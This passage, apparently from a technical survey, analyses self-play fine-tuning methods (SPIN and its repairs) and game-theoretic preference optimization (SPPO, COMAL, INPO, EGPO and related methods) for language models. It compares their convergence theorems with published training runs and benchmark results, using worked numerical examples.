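$$p_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; p_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

A prompt with two possible responses, A and B, shows where this comes from. Suppose the dataset gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the model gives each half the time. In 40% of pairs the dataset's response is A and the model's is B, and in 10% the reverse holds. The remaining pairs have identical responses, so their loss is constant. The part of the loss that training can change is $0.4\,\ell(z) + 0.1\,\ell(-z)$, which is lowest at $z = \ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.386$. Here $z$ is $\lambda$ times the change in the log-odds of A over B, so the log-odds rise by $1.386/\lambda$. The model's log-odds start at 0 and the data's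 are $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, also 1.386, so the update closes a fraction $1/\lambda$ of the gap.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of A after 1 iteration | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.941 |
| 0.4 | 0.970 | 0.150 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | about $10^{-48}$ | almost exactly 1 |

With $\lambda = 2$, each iteration closes half the remaining gap, and A gains 0.167, then 0.072, then 0.032. With $\lambda = 1$, one exact iteration copies the data, and later iterations change nothing. With $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1, the update overshoots by less each time. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it alternates forever between two policies, and below 0.5 each overshoot is larger than the last.

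Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. If $\lambda$ is at least 1, each exact iteration multiplies the KL divergence of the data from the model by at most $1 - 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, each iteration at least halves the divergence. In the example it falls faster, from 0.193 to 0.044 to 0.010.

Most of the published run lies outside this range. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ (written as $\beta$ in their appendix) for the first three iterations and raised it to 5 only for the fourth. Exact updates at 0.1 would make the model swing wildly, as the last row of the table shows, but their model did not. Its training must therefore have stopped far short of the minimum that the theorem describes.

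A real run could hardly reach that minimum. The loss has a finite minimum in the example only because some pairs have B as the dataset's response and A as the model's. In the experiment, each prompt came with one response from the dataset and one from the latest model. With no reversed pairs for that prompt, the loss keeps falling as training makes the dataset's response more likely relative to the other. A small learning rate and only two passes over the data per iteration limit the change.

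So the theorem does not explain why SPIN needs several iterations. At $\lambda = 1$, one exact iteration would be enough, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ it would go too far. A better explanation is that each iteration stops early and its losing responses go out of date. Once the new model no longer writes like the old one, it learns little from distinguishing the old model's responses from the dataset's. Chen and colleagues found that extra passes over the first iteration's data brought only modest gains after the second pass, and never matched the next iteration's score with fresh responses.

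### What the experiment found

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on UltraChat200k, a collection of 200,000 dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts and responses from the same collection. From the second iteration onwards, they trained against the combined responses of the two most recent opponents. They measured progress by the average score on the six tests of the HuggingFace Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover science, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

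The average score rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations, with gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. More than three quarters of the total gain came from two tests. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. Scores on two of the other tests fell slightly.

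The shrinking gains look like the geometric pattern in the table, and Chen and colleagues took them as a sign that the model had reached a limiting point. But they had also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations and raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold for the last one, because they expected the model to be close to convergence. Both changes are meant to make updates smaller, so the final gain of 0.19 is weak evidence that the model had nothing left to learn.

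The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more impressive. Another pass of fine-tuning over UltraChat200k lowered the average to 57.23, while SPIN gained 5 points from a quarter of the same data. The model's own responses therefore helped as negative examples. In its second iteration, SPIN also overtook a DPO model that had started from the same checkpoint, trained on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, and scored 61.31. When Chen and colleagues ran DPO on those comparisons after the last SPIN iteration, the average rose again, to 64.05.

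SPIN's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is smaller in other settings. Li and colleagues compared SPIN with ordinary fine-tuning on three models, using 50,000 UltraChat examples. Averaged over four tests, Qwen3-4B scored 64.8 after three iterations of SPIN and 64.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The averages were 64.5 and 64.3 for Mistral-7B, and 73.4 and 73.3 for Qwen3-14B. SPIN did better on GSM8K, by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B. One likely reason Chen and colleagues found a larger advantage is that their model had already been trained on the whole dataset once, so more ordinary fine-tuning could add little.

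The data also complicates the claim that SPIN learns from people. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human-annotated, but note that UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo models. The 7-billion-parameter model was therefore learning to write like a stronger model, which is a form of distillation. The experiment doesn't test how close SPIN can bring a model to human experts.

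### A game between an imitator and a critic

Li and colleagues place SPIN in an older family of methods called adversarial imitation learning, developed largely for robots and simulated control tasks. A policy $\pi$ tries to behave like an expert $\pi^*$, while a critic looks for a reward function $r$ that tells the two apart. In its simplest form, the payoff is the difference between their average rewards:

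$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$$

The critic tries to increase $J$ and the policy tries to reduce it, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1. In the two-response example, the best critic gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1. The average reward is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on the data and 0 on the model's responses, so the critic's payoff is 0.6. If the model copies the data exactly, the payoff is zero for every reward function. The value of the game is zero, and the policy can guarantee it by copying the data.

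Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have the same structure. One network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the influence of GANs and note that, with a linear loss, their objective reduces to that of the Wasserstein GAN. Unlike a GAN, which trains two separate networks, SPIN builds its critic from two successive versions of one language model.

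The name "self-play" is therefore accurate about where the opponent comes from, but SPIN's equilibrium is different in kind from Go's. An equilibrium policy in Go would win at least half its games against any other policy. In SPIN, equilibrium means only that a critic can't distinguish the policy's responses from the dataset's. If a judge compared those responses with another policy's, the other policy could win every time.

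This game does meet some of the conditions for convergence. The payoffs stay fixed because the dataset doesn't change, and the players' interests are strictly opposed. The policy's update, which multiplies $p_t$ by $e^{r/\lambda}$, is multiplicative weights with a step size of $1/\lambda$. Li and colleagues can therefore use the standard argument from low regret. They prove that after $K$ iterations the duality gap of the average policy and the average reward is at most of order

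$$\frac{(D+B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed, and $D$ and $B$ bound how far the policies and rewards can lie from their targets. Quadrupling the number of iterations halves this bound.

However, the theorem covers a more restricted algorithm than SPIN. It assumes a linear loss, while SPIN's is logistic. It also assumes that the critic's rewards change gradually from one iteration to the next, but SPIN's critic starts afresh each time and learns to separate the dataset from recent responses. Finally, the theorem requires bounded rewards, and SPIN's implicit reward, $\lambda \log(p_\theta/p_t)$, grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches zero, so there is no finite $R_{\max}$ and the bound is vacuous.

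Even where the theorem applies, it covers the average iterate. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation because developers evaluate and use the last model. Their result that the KL divergence shrinks does cover the last model, but only under exact training with $\lambda$ of at least 1.

### Why later iterations can lose ground

The steady rise that Chen and colleagues reported did not continue when another group ran SPIN for longer. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran it for five iterations on two models, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples, and averaged the scores from ten tests. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, repeated the experiment on one of the models with a partly different set of tests.

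| SPIN run | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, six tests (Chen and colleagues) | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | not run |
| Zephyr-7B, ten tests (*SPACE*) | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Mistral-7B, ten tests (*SPACE*) | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Zephyr-7B, ten tests (*Triplets Better Than Pairs*) | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |

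In all three of the longer runs, the average peaks at the third iteration and then falls slightly, by between 0.5 and 1.0 points. On Mistral-7B, the fall of 0.8 points could be partly chance, since the average had moved by 1.5 points between the second and third iterations. But the same pattern in three runs is less likely to be chance. Li and colleagues stopped their SPIN runs after three iterations, too early to see it.

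*SPACE* attributes the problem to SPIN's loss. When the model's response to a prompt is identical to the dataset's, the two terms in the loss cancel, so the loss is constant and any policy minimizes it. This is true of a single pair of identical responses, but the loss can still constrain the model when the two distributions match, because two draws from the same distribution usually differ. Suppose that the model and the dataset both give response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time. The responses then differ in 32% of pairs, and A comes from the dataset in half of these and from the model in the other half. These pairs contribute $0.16\,\ell(z) + 0.16\,\ell(-z)$ to the loss. For the logistic loss, this has a single minimum at $z = 0$, where the model does not change.

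The argument would hold for a linear loss, where the two terms cancel for every $z$. It would also hold for the formula that *SPACE* gives for SPIN, which applies $\ell$ to each response separately and subtracts the results. But Chen and colleagues apply $\ell$ to the difference, and with the logistic function that loss does not become constant.

Li and colleagues suggest a more plausible cause. For some prompts the model's response is at least as good as the dataset's, yet SPIN always treats it as the loser, so the critic fits accidental differences between the two. Such pairs should become more common as the model improves, so a growing share of the training signal would be noise. They also found that SPIN trains unevenly. The size of its gradient, which determines how strongly the loss pushes on the model's weights, started near 10,000 and soon fell to about 0.0001.

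### Three repairs

SPACE, the method that gives its paper its name, replaces the comparison with a classification. The model learns to label each response separately as coming from the dataset or from the old model. With equal numbers of each, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right) - \log\sigma\left(-\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_t(y'|x)}\right)$$

This fixes a weakness that SPIN shares with DPO: the loss can fall just as far when both responses become less likely as when the better one becomes more likely. If both start at a probability of 0.10, the SPACE loss is 0.81 when the dataset's response rises to 0.20 and the model's drops to 0.05, but 0.99 when they drop to 0.08 and 0.02. Minimizing it therefore favours raising the probability of the dataset's response. Wang and colleagues saw the problem in the first iteration of SPIN on Mistral-7B, where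 the dataset's responses became less likely but the gap widened because the probability of the model's own responses fell faster.

The SPACE loss is provably lowest when the model matches the data distribution, and a model that reaches this distribution provably stays there. Exact SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ has both properties too, so these proofs do not show that SPACE is more stable than SPIN. The evidence for that is experimental. Over five iterations, SPACE raised Mistral-7B's score from 48.42 to 52.43 and Zephyr-7B's from 44.88 to 49.00, improving both models at every iteration.

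T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third response, written by the initial model, for each prompt. The model learns to score the dataset's response above its own latest one, and its latest one above the initial model's. The second comparison is meant to keep training stable when the latest responses become hard to tell from the dataset's.

T-SPIN also drops the reference policy and uses the log probability itself as the score. SPIN's score measures only how much a response's probability has risen since the last iteration. Suppose the dataset's response rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while the model's own response falls from 0.10 to 0.09. The dataset's response scores higher, but the model is still four and a half times as likely to write its own. Wang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in nearly half of their samples.

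T-SPIN raised Zephyr-7B's average score from 38.56 to 43.47 over five iterations, and the score never fell between iterations. SPIN peaked at 41.14. T-SPIN without the third response still reached 41.79, so both changes seem to help.

But without the reference policy, training can move a model away from the data distribution even after the model has matched it. Suppose the model already matches the data in the two-response example, giving A 80% of the time, and the initial model gave A half the time. With the paper's default settings, a model that exactly minimizes the T-SPIN loss would give A 54% of the time. In practice, training stops long before it reaches that minimum, which may be why the scores don't drop.

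Li and colleagues propose a third repair, SPIF. Its squared loss pushes the reward of the dataset's responses towards a fixed positive number and the reward of the model's own responses towards the matching negative one (0.5 and −0.5 in their main experiments). In the underlying theory, this amounts to minimizing a chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the best critic's rewards always stay between those two numbers. Suppose the dataset gives a response 20% of the time and the model gives it one time in a million. The log-ratio behind SPIN's reward is then 12.2, while the best critic's reward in SPIF is just under 0.5.

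SPIF's gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. After three iterations, Qwen3-4B averaged 66.7 on the four tests with SPIF, 65.7 with SPACE and 64.8 with SPIN. Li and colleagues continued SPIF to six iterations but gained little more.

### The dataset as a ceiling

None of these repairs changes what the model learns from. *SPACE* tests whether more of the model's own responses can make up for a fixed set of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues generated one, three or seven responses for each demonstration. On Mistral-7B, the average scores were 50.18, 51.25 and 51.06 after the first iteration, and 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75 after the third. With more responses, the model improved faster at first but scored no higher by the third iteration.

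Convergence is the self-play guarantee that SPIN comes closest to providing. With exact training and a suitable $\lambda$, the last policy approaches an equilibrium without averaging. But that equilibrium is the data distribution, and the published runs meet neither condition, because they stopped each iteration early and mostly used a $\lambda$ well below the range in which exact updates converge.

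The claim that the model improves at every iteration has even less support. Under the same ideal conditions, each iteration brings the model closer to the data, but that doesn't necessarily make it better. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations give A, the correct answer to a question, and 20% give B, a common mistake. A model that starts at 50% accuracy will improve, but only to 80%, and one that starts at 95% will get worse. With $\lambda = 2$, the second model's accuracy falls to 90% after one iteration and 86% after two, and continues to fall toward 80%.

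SPIN does not offer progress beyond human data because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, its fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model's performance. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion about every method of this kind. A model can still beat its demonstrators on a particular test, since tests don't measure how closely it imitates them, but the loss doesn't train it to do so. Chen and colleagues suggest that going further, perhaps to superhuman performance, would require a target that changes during training.

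## Do the equilibrium guarantees survive when a preference model scores the game?

The guarantees survive as theorems, but the training runs that cite them meet few of the conditions. In the preference game, two policies answer the same prompt and a preference model compares the answers. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$. The payoff to a policy $\pi$ against a rival $\pi'$ is its win rate, averaged over prompts:

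$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

One of the two responses must win each comparison, so the payoffs add to 1 and the game is constant-sum. If the judge is biased toward the response shown first, the payoffs no longer add to 1, but averaging its verdicts over both orders corrects this.

An equilibrium policy of this game, the von Neumann winner, wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. Because the game is symmetric, a player who sees the other's policy before choosing can copy it and win exactly half the time. The player who chooses second can therefore always get at least one half, and the player who chooses first cannot guarantee more than one half. By the minimax theorem, the best amount each can secure is the same, so it is one half, and some policy guarantees it.

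### When one score is enough

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score is the best reply to every opponent. Take three responses A, B and C with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Against an opponent that picks among them at random, A, B and C win 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. Against one that always answers A, they win 50%, 27% and 12%. A comes first in both cases. The unpenalized equilibrium is to always answer A, and maximizing the score gives the same policy without any game theory.

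The equilibrium is just as simple under a weaker condition, that one response beats each alternative more than half the time. Always giving this response, called a Condorcet winner, is the only equilibrium, because any policy that sometimes gives something else loses to it on average. Players need to randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner, which, ties aside, means that the strongest responses form a cycle.

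Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If a large group of people each picked a ranking at random, majority preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time. Real opinions are not random, so this figure is only a point of comparison.

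The case for cycles in practice rests largely on older studies of human choice. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, cite a 1954 study for cycles in population preferences, and Wu and colleagues cite a 1969 study for inconsistent choices by individuals. Wu and colleagues also note that Munos and colleagues found that a model trained to directly compare two responses predicts preferences more accurately than Bradley-Terry scores do. But preferences can depart from Bradley-Terry without forming a cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C only 75% of the time, no Bradley-Terry scores fit all three rates exactly, yet A is still the best of the three responses.

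*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough check for cycles among trained models. It compared the best policies from four iterative training runs, using a single preference model as the judge. Scores of 0, 0.06, 0.21 and 0.25 for the four policies reproduce all six head-to-head win rates to within half a percentage point, so these win rates have almost no cyclic component. However, they are averages over many prompts, and cycles on individual prompts could cancel out. The case for solving the game instead of fitting a score depends heavily on how often a model's responses to a single prompt form a cycle, which is still an open question.

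### From multiplicative weights to SPPO

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), the method of Wu and colleagues, applies multiplicative weights to the preference game, with the current policy as its own opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}}{Z_t}$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from the current policy, and the normalizer $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add to 1. No computer can apply this formula to every possible response, so SPPO trains a network to approximate it. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a target for each response:

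$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t) - \ln Z_t$$

SPPO draws several responses from $\pi_t$, estimates the win rate of each against the whole sample, and fits the left side to the right by least squares. In practice it also replaces $\ln Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$. The loss for one response is then

$$\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

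where $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. With $\eta = 1$, one that wins 70% has a target of 0.2, which means raising its probability by 22%. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between a winner and a loser, whereas this loss gives each of them a target of its own.

Theorem 4.1 of Wu and colleagues covers the version with the true normalizer. It assumes that the network can fit the targets exactly. If the step size $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, then after $T$ iterations the average iterate $\bar\pi_T$ satisfies

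$$\max_\pi P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T) - \min_\pi P(\bar\pi_T \succ \pi) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

The left side is the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds one half. The proof applies Freund and Schapire's regret argument to a policy that plays itself.

### What three iterations can guarantee

The published SPPO runs differ from the theorem on almost every point.

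| | Theorem 4.1 | Published run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the guarantee, or deployed | Average of all iterates | Last iterate |
| Normalizer | Exact value of $\ln Z_t$ for each prompt | $\eta/2$ for every prompt |
| Responses in the loss | Drawn from the current policy | Highest- and lowest-scoring of five samples |
| Fit to the targets | Exact | One pass over about 20,000 prompts |
| Step size $\eta$ | Of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
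| Iterations | As many as the desired error requires | Three |

Running too few iterations can by itself remove the guarantee. For a rival 10 nats from the starting policy, the regret bound limits the rival's margin over 50% to 0.05 only after 2,000 iterations, and with just three iterations it gives no information.

Longer responses can require many more iterations. Suppose a rival always gives one particular 200-token answer, and the starting policy gives each token of it a probability of 0.6. The rival is then about 102 nats from the starting policy, and the same margin takes about 20,000 iterations. Wu and colleagues also split their prompts into three parts and used a different part in each iteration. Each training prompt's game therefore lasted one round, and any further progress on it had to come from generalization across prompts.

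The step size makes the run depart further from the theorem. At $\eta = 1{,}000$, the term $\eta/8$ in the regret bound is 125, regardless of the run's length. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons gets a target of +100, which would require multiplying its probability by about $10^{43}$. This is impossible for any response that starts with a probability above $10^{-43}$. As in self-play fine-tuning, training stops far short of the loss's minimum, and the learning rate and the amount of data determine how far the policy moves.

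The constant normalizer also matters at this step size. Wu and colleagues derive $\eta/2$ by assuming that every comparison between two responses is a fair coin toss. They also work out the opposite case, in which the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins. The normalizer is then $\ln((e^\eta - 1)/\eta)$, which is 993 at $\eta = 1{,}000$, not 500. For a response that wins 90% of its comparisons, the exact target is 900 − 993 = −93, so its probability should fall to make room for still better responses. SPPO's target is 900 − 500 = +400, which raises the response's probability instead.

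Wu and colleagues reply that the constant need not be exact, because it serves as a baseline. Policy-gradient training raises a response's probability in proportion to its reward, and subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the average update. This is a good defence of SPPO as a policy-gradient method, but it holds only for responses drawn from the current policy, and SPPO keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each sample. The argument also does not defend the convergence theorem, which concerns multiplicative weights, so the theorem does not explain why SPPO may work well.

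### A game with three responses

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on a game small enough to solve by hand. Response $b$ beats $a$ 90% of the time, $c$ beats $b$ 90% of the time, and $a$ beats $c$ 80% of the time. In a cycle of three, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to how far the winner's win rate exceeds 50% in the match between the other two. That margin is 40 percentage points between $b$ and $c$, 30 between $a$ and $c$, and 40 between $a$ and $b$, so the only equilibrium gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

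All the methods started from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), a policy that loses to $c$ 64% of the time. Iterative DPO moved to a policy that nearly always gave one response, then in the next round to a policy that nearly always gave another response that beat it. Iterative identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, also cycled. Minimizing that loss exactly amounts to one step of multiplicative weights. SPPO behaved much the same way, despite its constant normalizer.

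Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), a method by Zhang and colleagues, penalizes both players for departing from a reference policy. It converged, but not to the equilibrium. COMAL, a method by Liu and colleagues, did converge to the equilibrium. It solves the penalized game, makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats, which is the proximal-point method.

The table gives a worked example of the difference between exact multiplicative weights with a step size of 10 and exact COMAL with the equivalent penalty weight of 0.1. The win rate is what the best possible rival would achieve.

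| Iteration | Multiplicative weights: $(a, b, c)$ | Best rival | COMAL: $(a, b, c)$ | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 64.0% | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 64.0% |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.21, 0.75) | 64.3% | (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) | 52.9% |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.01, 0.89) | 76.5% | (0.36, 0.24, 0.40) | 52.5% |
| 3 | (0.68, 0.00, 0.32) | 64.1% | (0.38, 0.26, 0.36) | 50.7% |

With this penalty and the starting policy as its reference, INPO would stop at the policy COMAL reaches after one iteration, which still loses to $c$ 53% of the time.

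But a COMAL iteration takes much more computation than a step of multiplicative weights, because it contains a whole training run. Liu and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights solves the penalized game at a geometric rate if its steps are small enough. At a penalty weight of 0.1, their bound guarantees only that the divergence from the solution shrinks by about 1% per step, so reducing it a hundredfold could take about 470 steps. In a language model, each step means generating responses, labelling them and training on the labels. When they applied COMAL to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they first changed the reference policy after 12 such steps.

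### Which equilibrium each method reaches

Some methods with a last-iterate guarantee converge to the equilibrium of a penalized game, while others converge to the equilibrium of the original game. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that all the game-theoretic preference algorithms it discusses target the penalized game's equilibrium.

In Nash-MD, an early example by Munos and colleagues, the policy plays each step against a blend of itself and the reference policy, which pulls it back towards the reference. INPO puts the penalty into a loss on pairs of responses, so it needs no estimate of win rates. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to SPPO's loss and allows measures of distance other than the usual KL divergence. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two-level scheme as COMAL and calls the reference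 policy a magnet.

| Method | Where the last iterate converges | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Penalized equilibrium | A separate parameter for every response |
| INPO | Penalized equilibrium, with an error of order $1/T$ | The policy stays near the reference policy throughout training |
| RSPO | Equilibrium of the game with the chosen penalty | A strongly convex penalty, small steps and fresh samples from the current policy |
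| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Original equilibrium | The starting policy can give every response; each penalized game is solved exactly or nearly so |
| COMAL | Original equilibrium | Exact solutions; some equilibrium uses every response that the starting policy can give |

Some of these assumptions are doubtful. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, note that nobody has verified INPO's assumption and that it is not straightforward to verify. Tang and colleagues found that win rates fell as they increased the penalty on the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies in the usual formula. They attribute this to a violation of their own convexity condition.

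COMAL assumes that the equilibrium policy uses every response the starting policy can give, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. At an equilibrium, no response can win more than half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The policy wins exactly half against itself, so every response it uses must also win exactly half. A language model gives every string some small probability, so under COMAL's assumption even gibberish must win half the time. The assumption therefore fails if any response is clearly worse than the rest. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove convergence for the same scheme without this assumption, but their theorem gives no rate, so a developer cannot use it to decide how many times to update the reference policy.

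Liu and colleagues object that a penalized equilibrium loses the 50% guarantee. It does, but a weaker guarantee remains. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the equilibrium policy with penalty weight $\beta$. No rival can gain in the penalized game, so for every rival $\pi$

$$P(\pi_\beta \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The guarantee weakens gradually as rivals become less like the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.01$, a rival 2 nats from the reference policy can win at most 52% of its comparisons, and one 10 nats away can win at most 60%.

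### Proofs that come closer to practice

More recent methods are designed to reach the original equilibrium without an inner training run. EGPO, from Zhou and colleagues, takes a trial step before each real one, and its last iterate converges to the penalized equilibrium at a geometric rate. With a small enough penalty, it reaches a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ in the original game after about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations, compared with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ for averaging. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.05 takes 20 iterations instead of 400.

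A small penalty makes EGPO more sensitive to noise, though. Errors in the estimated win rates leave a residual error proportional to $1/\beta^2$ at a given step size. Reducing $\beta$ tenfold to get closer to the original equilibrium therefore multiplies this error by 100. Human and model judges are both noisy, so the fast rate may be hard to achieve.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights, which needs no penalty. Earlier proofs assumed a unique equilibrium, which is unlikely for language. If the judge treats two wordings of an answer identically, an equilibrium policy can divide the answer's probability between them in any proportion, so there are infinitely many equilibria. The new proof does not require uniqueness and shows that, after an initial period, the last iterate converges geometrically to an equilibrium of the original game.

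It has the same weakness as COMAL's proof, because it assumes an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. The bound on the initial period also grows with $1/\varepsilon_{\min}^6$, where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium. For 100 equally likely responses, that factor is $10^{12}$. Chen, Zhou and colleagues cite a result that the last iterate of a broad class of methods, including this one, can converge arbitrarily slowly even in games with two actions, so no convergence rate for these methods can hold for every preference model.

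All these theorems assume that training can adjust the policy's probability for each response separately. In a neural network, changing the probability of one response changes others, and the loss is no longer convex in the weights. Tiapkin and colleagues address this problem by studying Online IPO, which applies the IPO loss to fresh responses from the current policy. They show that it is equivalent to a simple policy-gradient method in self-play. The method's last iterate approaches the penalized equilibrium with high probability if the penalty is strong enough and the batches of data grow during training.

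Their proof requires the strong penalty because the opponent changes at every step, and if the penalty is too weak, the target can move faster than the policy can follow. Adding a second penalty, for departing from a recent version of the policy, removes this requirement. Their practical method, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of past weights as the recent version. The proofs still assume that a policy with a small gradient is close to optimal. Tiapkin and colleagues verify this for simple softmax policies and a class of well-behaved parameterizations, but it may not hold for a large language model.

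Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, prove convergence for a related method, SAIL, which maximizes a single objective and has no opponent or equilibrium. SAIL applies the DPO loss to responses from the current policy and accounts for how changing the policy changes the data. Its objective has a well-behaved single peak only near the starting policy, and the proof covers the region where $\beta$ times the distance the weights have moved is below about 0.174. In that region, the policy's implied probability that one response beats another always lies between 41% and 59%, so the policy has hardly learned any preferences.

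A large enough penalty on the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy extends the single peak to the whole permitted range of weights. Training then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the penalized objective using roughly $1/\varepsilon$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that training adjusts only the last layer of the network and keeps its weights within a fixed distance of their starting values. It also relies on Bradley-Terry scores, so it does not cover cycles. This kind of guarantee may be more relevant to a developer who believes that cycles are rare.

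### What the equilibrium is worth

A policy that reaches the equilibrium exactly is unbeatable only according to the preference model's scores. Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 70% of the time, but the preference model is biased toward length and gives the long answer a 55% chance of winning. The equilibrium policy always gives the long answer, so a policy that always gives the short one would beat it 70% of the time if people were the judges.

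If the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than $\delta$, the equilibrium policy wins at least $\tfrac12 - \delta$ of comparisons judged by people. An error limit of 5 percentage points would guarantee a win rate of at least 45%. But the limit has to hold for every response that the policy or a rival might give, which a low average error on a test set does not establish. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they compared IPO with SPPO. IPO's final policy beat SPPO's when scored by PairRM, the preference model used in training, but SPPO's did better on benchmarks scored by GPT-4. They suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long responses.

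Tang and colleagues argue that a preference model may be accurate only for responses like those of the reference policy, and that a penalty keeps the trained policy near them. The convergence proofs do not account for this purpose. Liu and colleagues and Wang, Ma and colleagues treat the distance between the penalized and original equilibria as an error to remove, which is right if the preference model is accurate everywhere. If it is not, moving to the original equilibrium may lead the policy to produce responses that the preference model scores least reliably.

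Even a perfect preference model leaves open how to combine the views of people who disagree. If $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, the equilibrium amounts to a voting rule. Wang, Ma and colleagues say it has "a variety of desirable consistency properties in social choice theory". Under one of these, Condorcet consistency, a response that beats every other by majority vote gets all the probability.

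Fitted scores do not always rank first the response that beats every other one. Suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the vote, while B beats C with 95%. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins. It therefore puts B first, with an average win rate of 72% against 51% for A, whereas the equilibrium policy chooses A.

The equilibrium also has a more general property, Smith consistency, which means that an equilibrium policy only gives responses from the Smith set. This set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If the policy gave responses from outside the set, a rival could replace them with members of the set and beat the policy more than half the time, which no rival can do against an equilibrium policy. So even when good responses beat one another in a cycle, the policy never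 gives a response that all of them beat.

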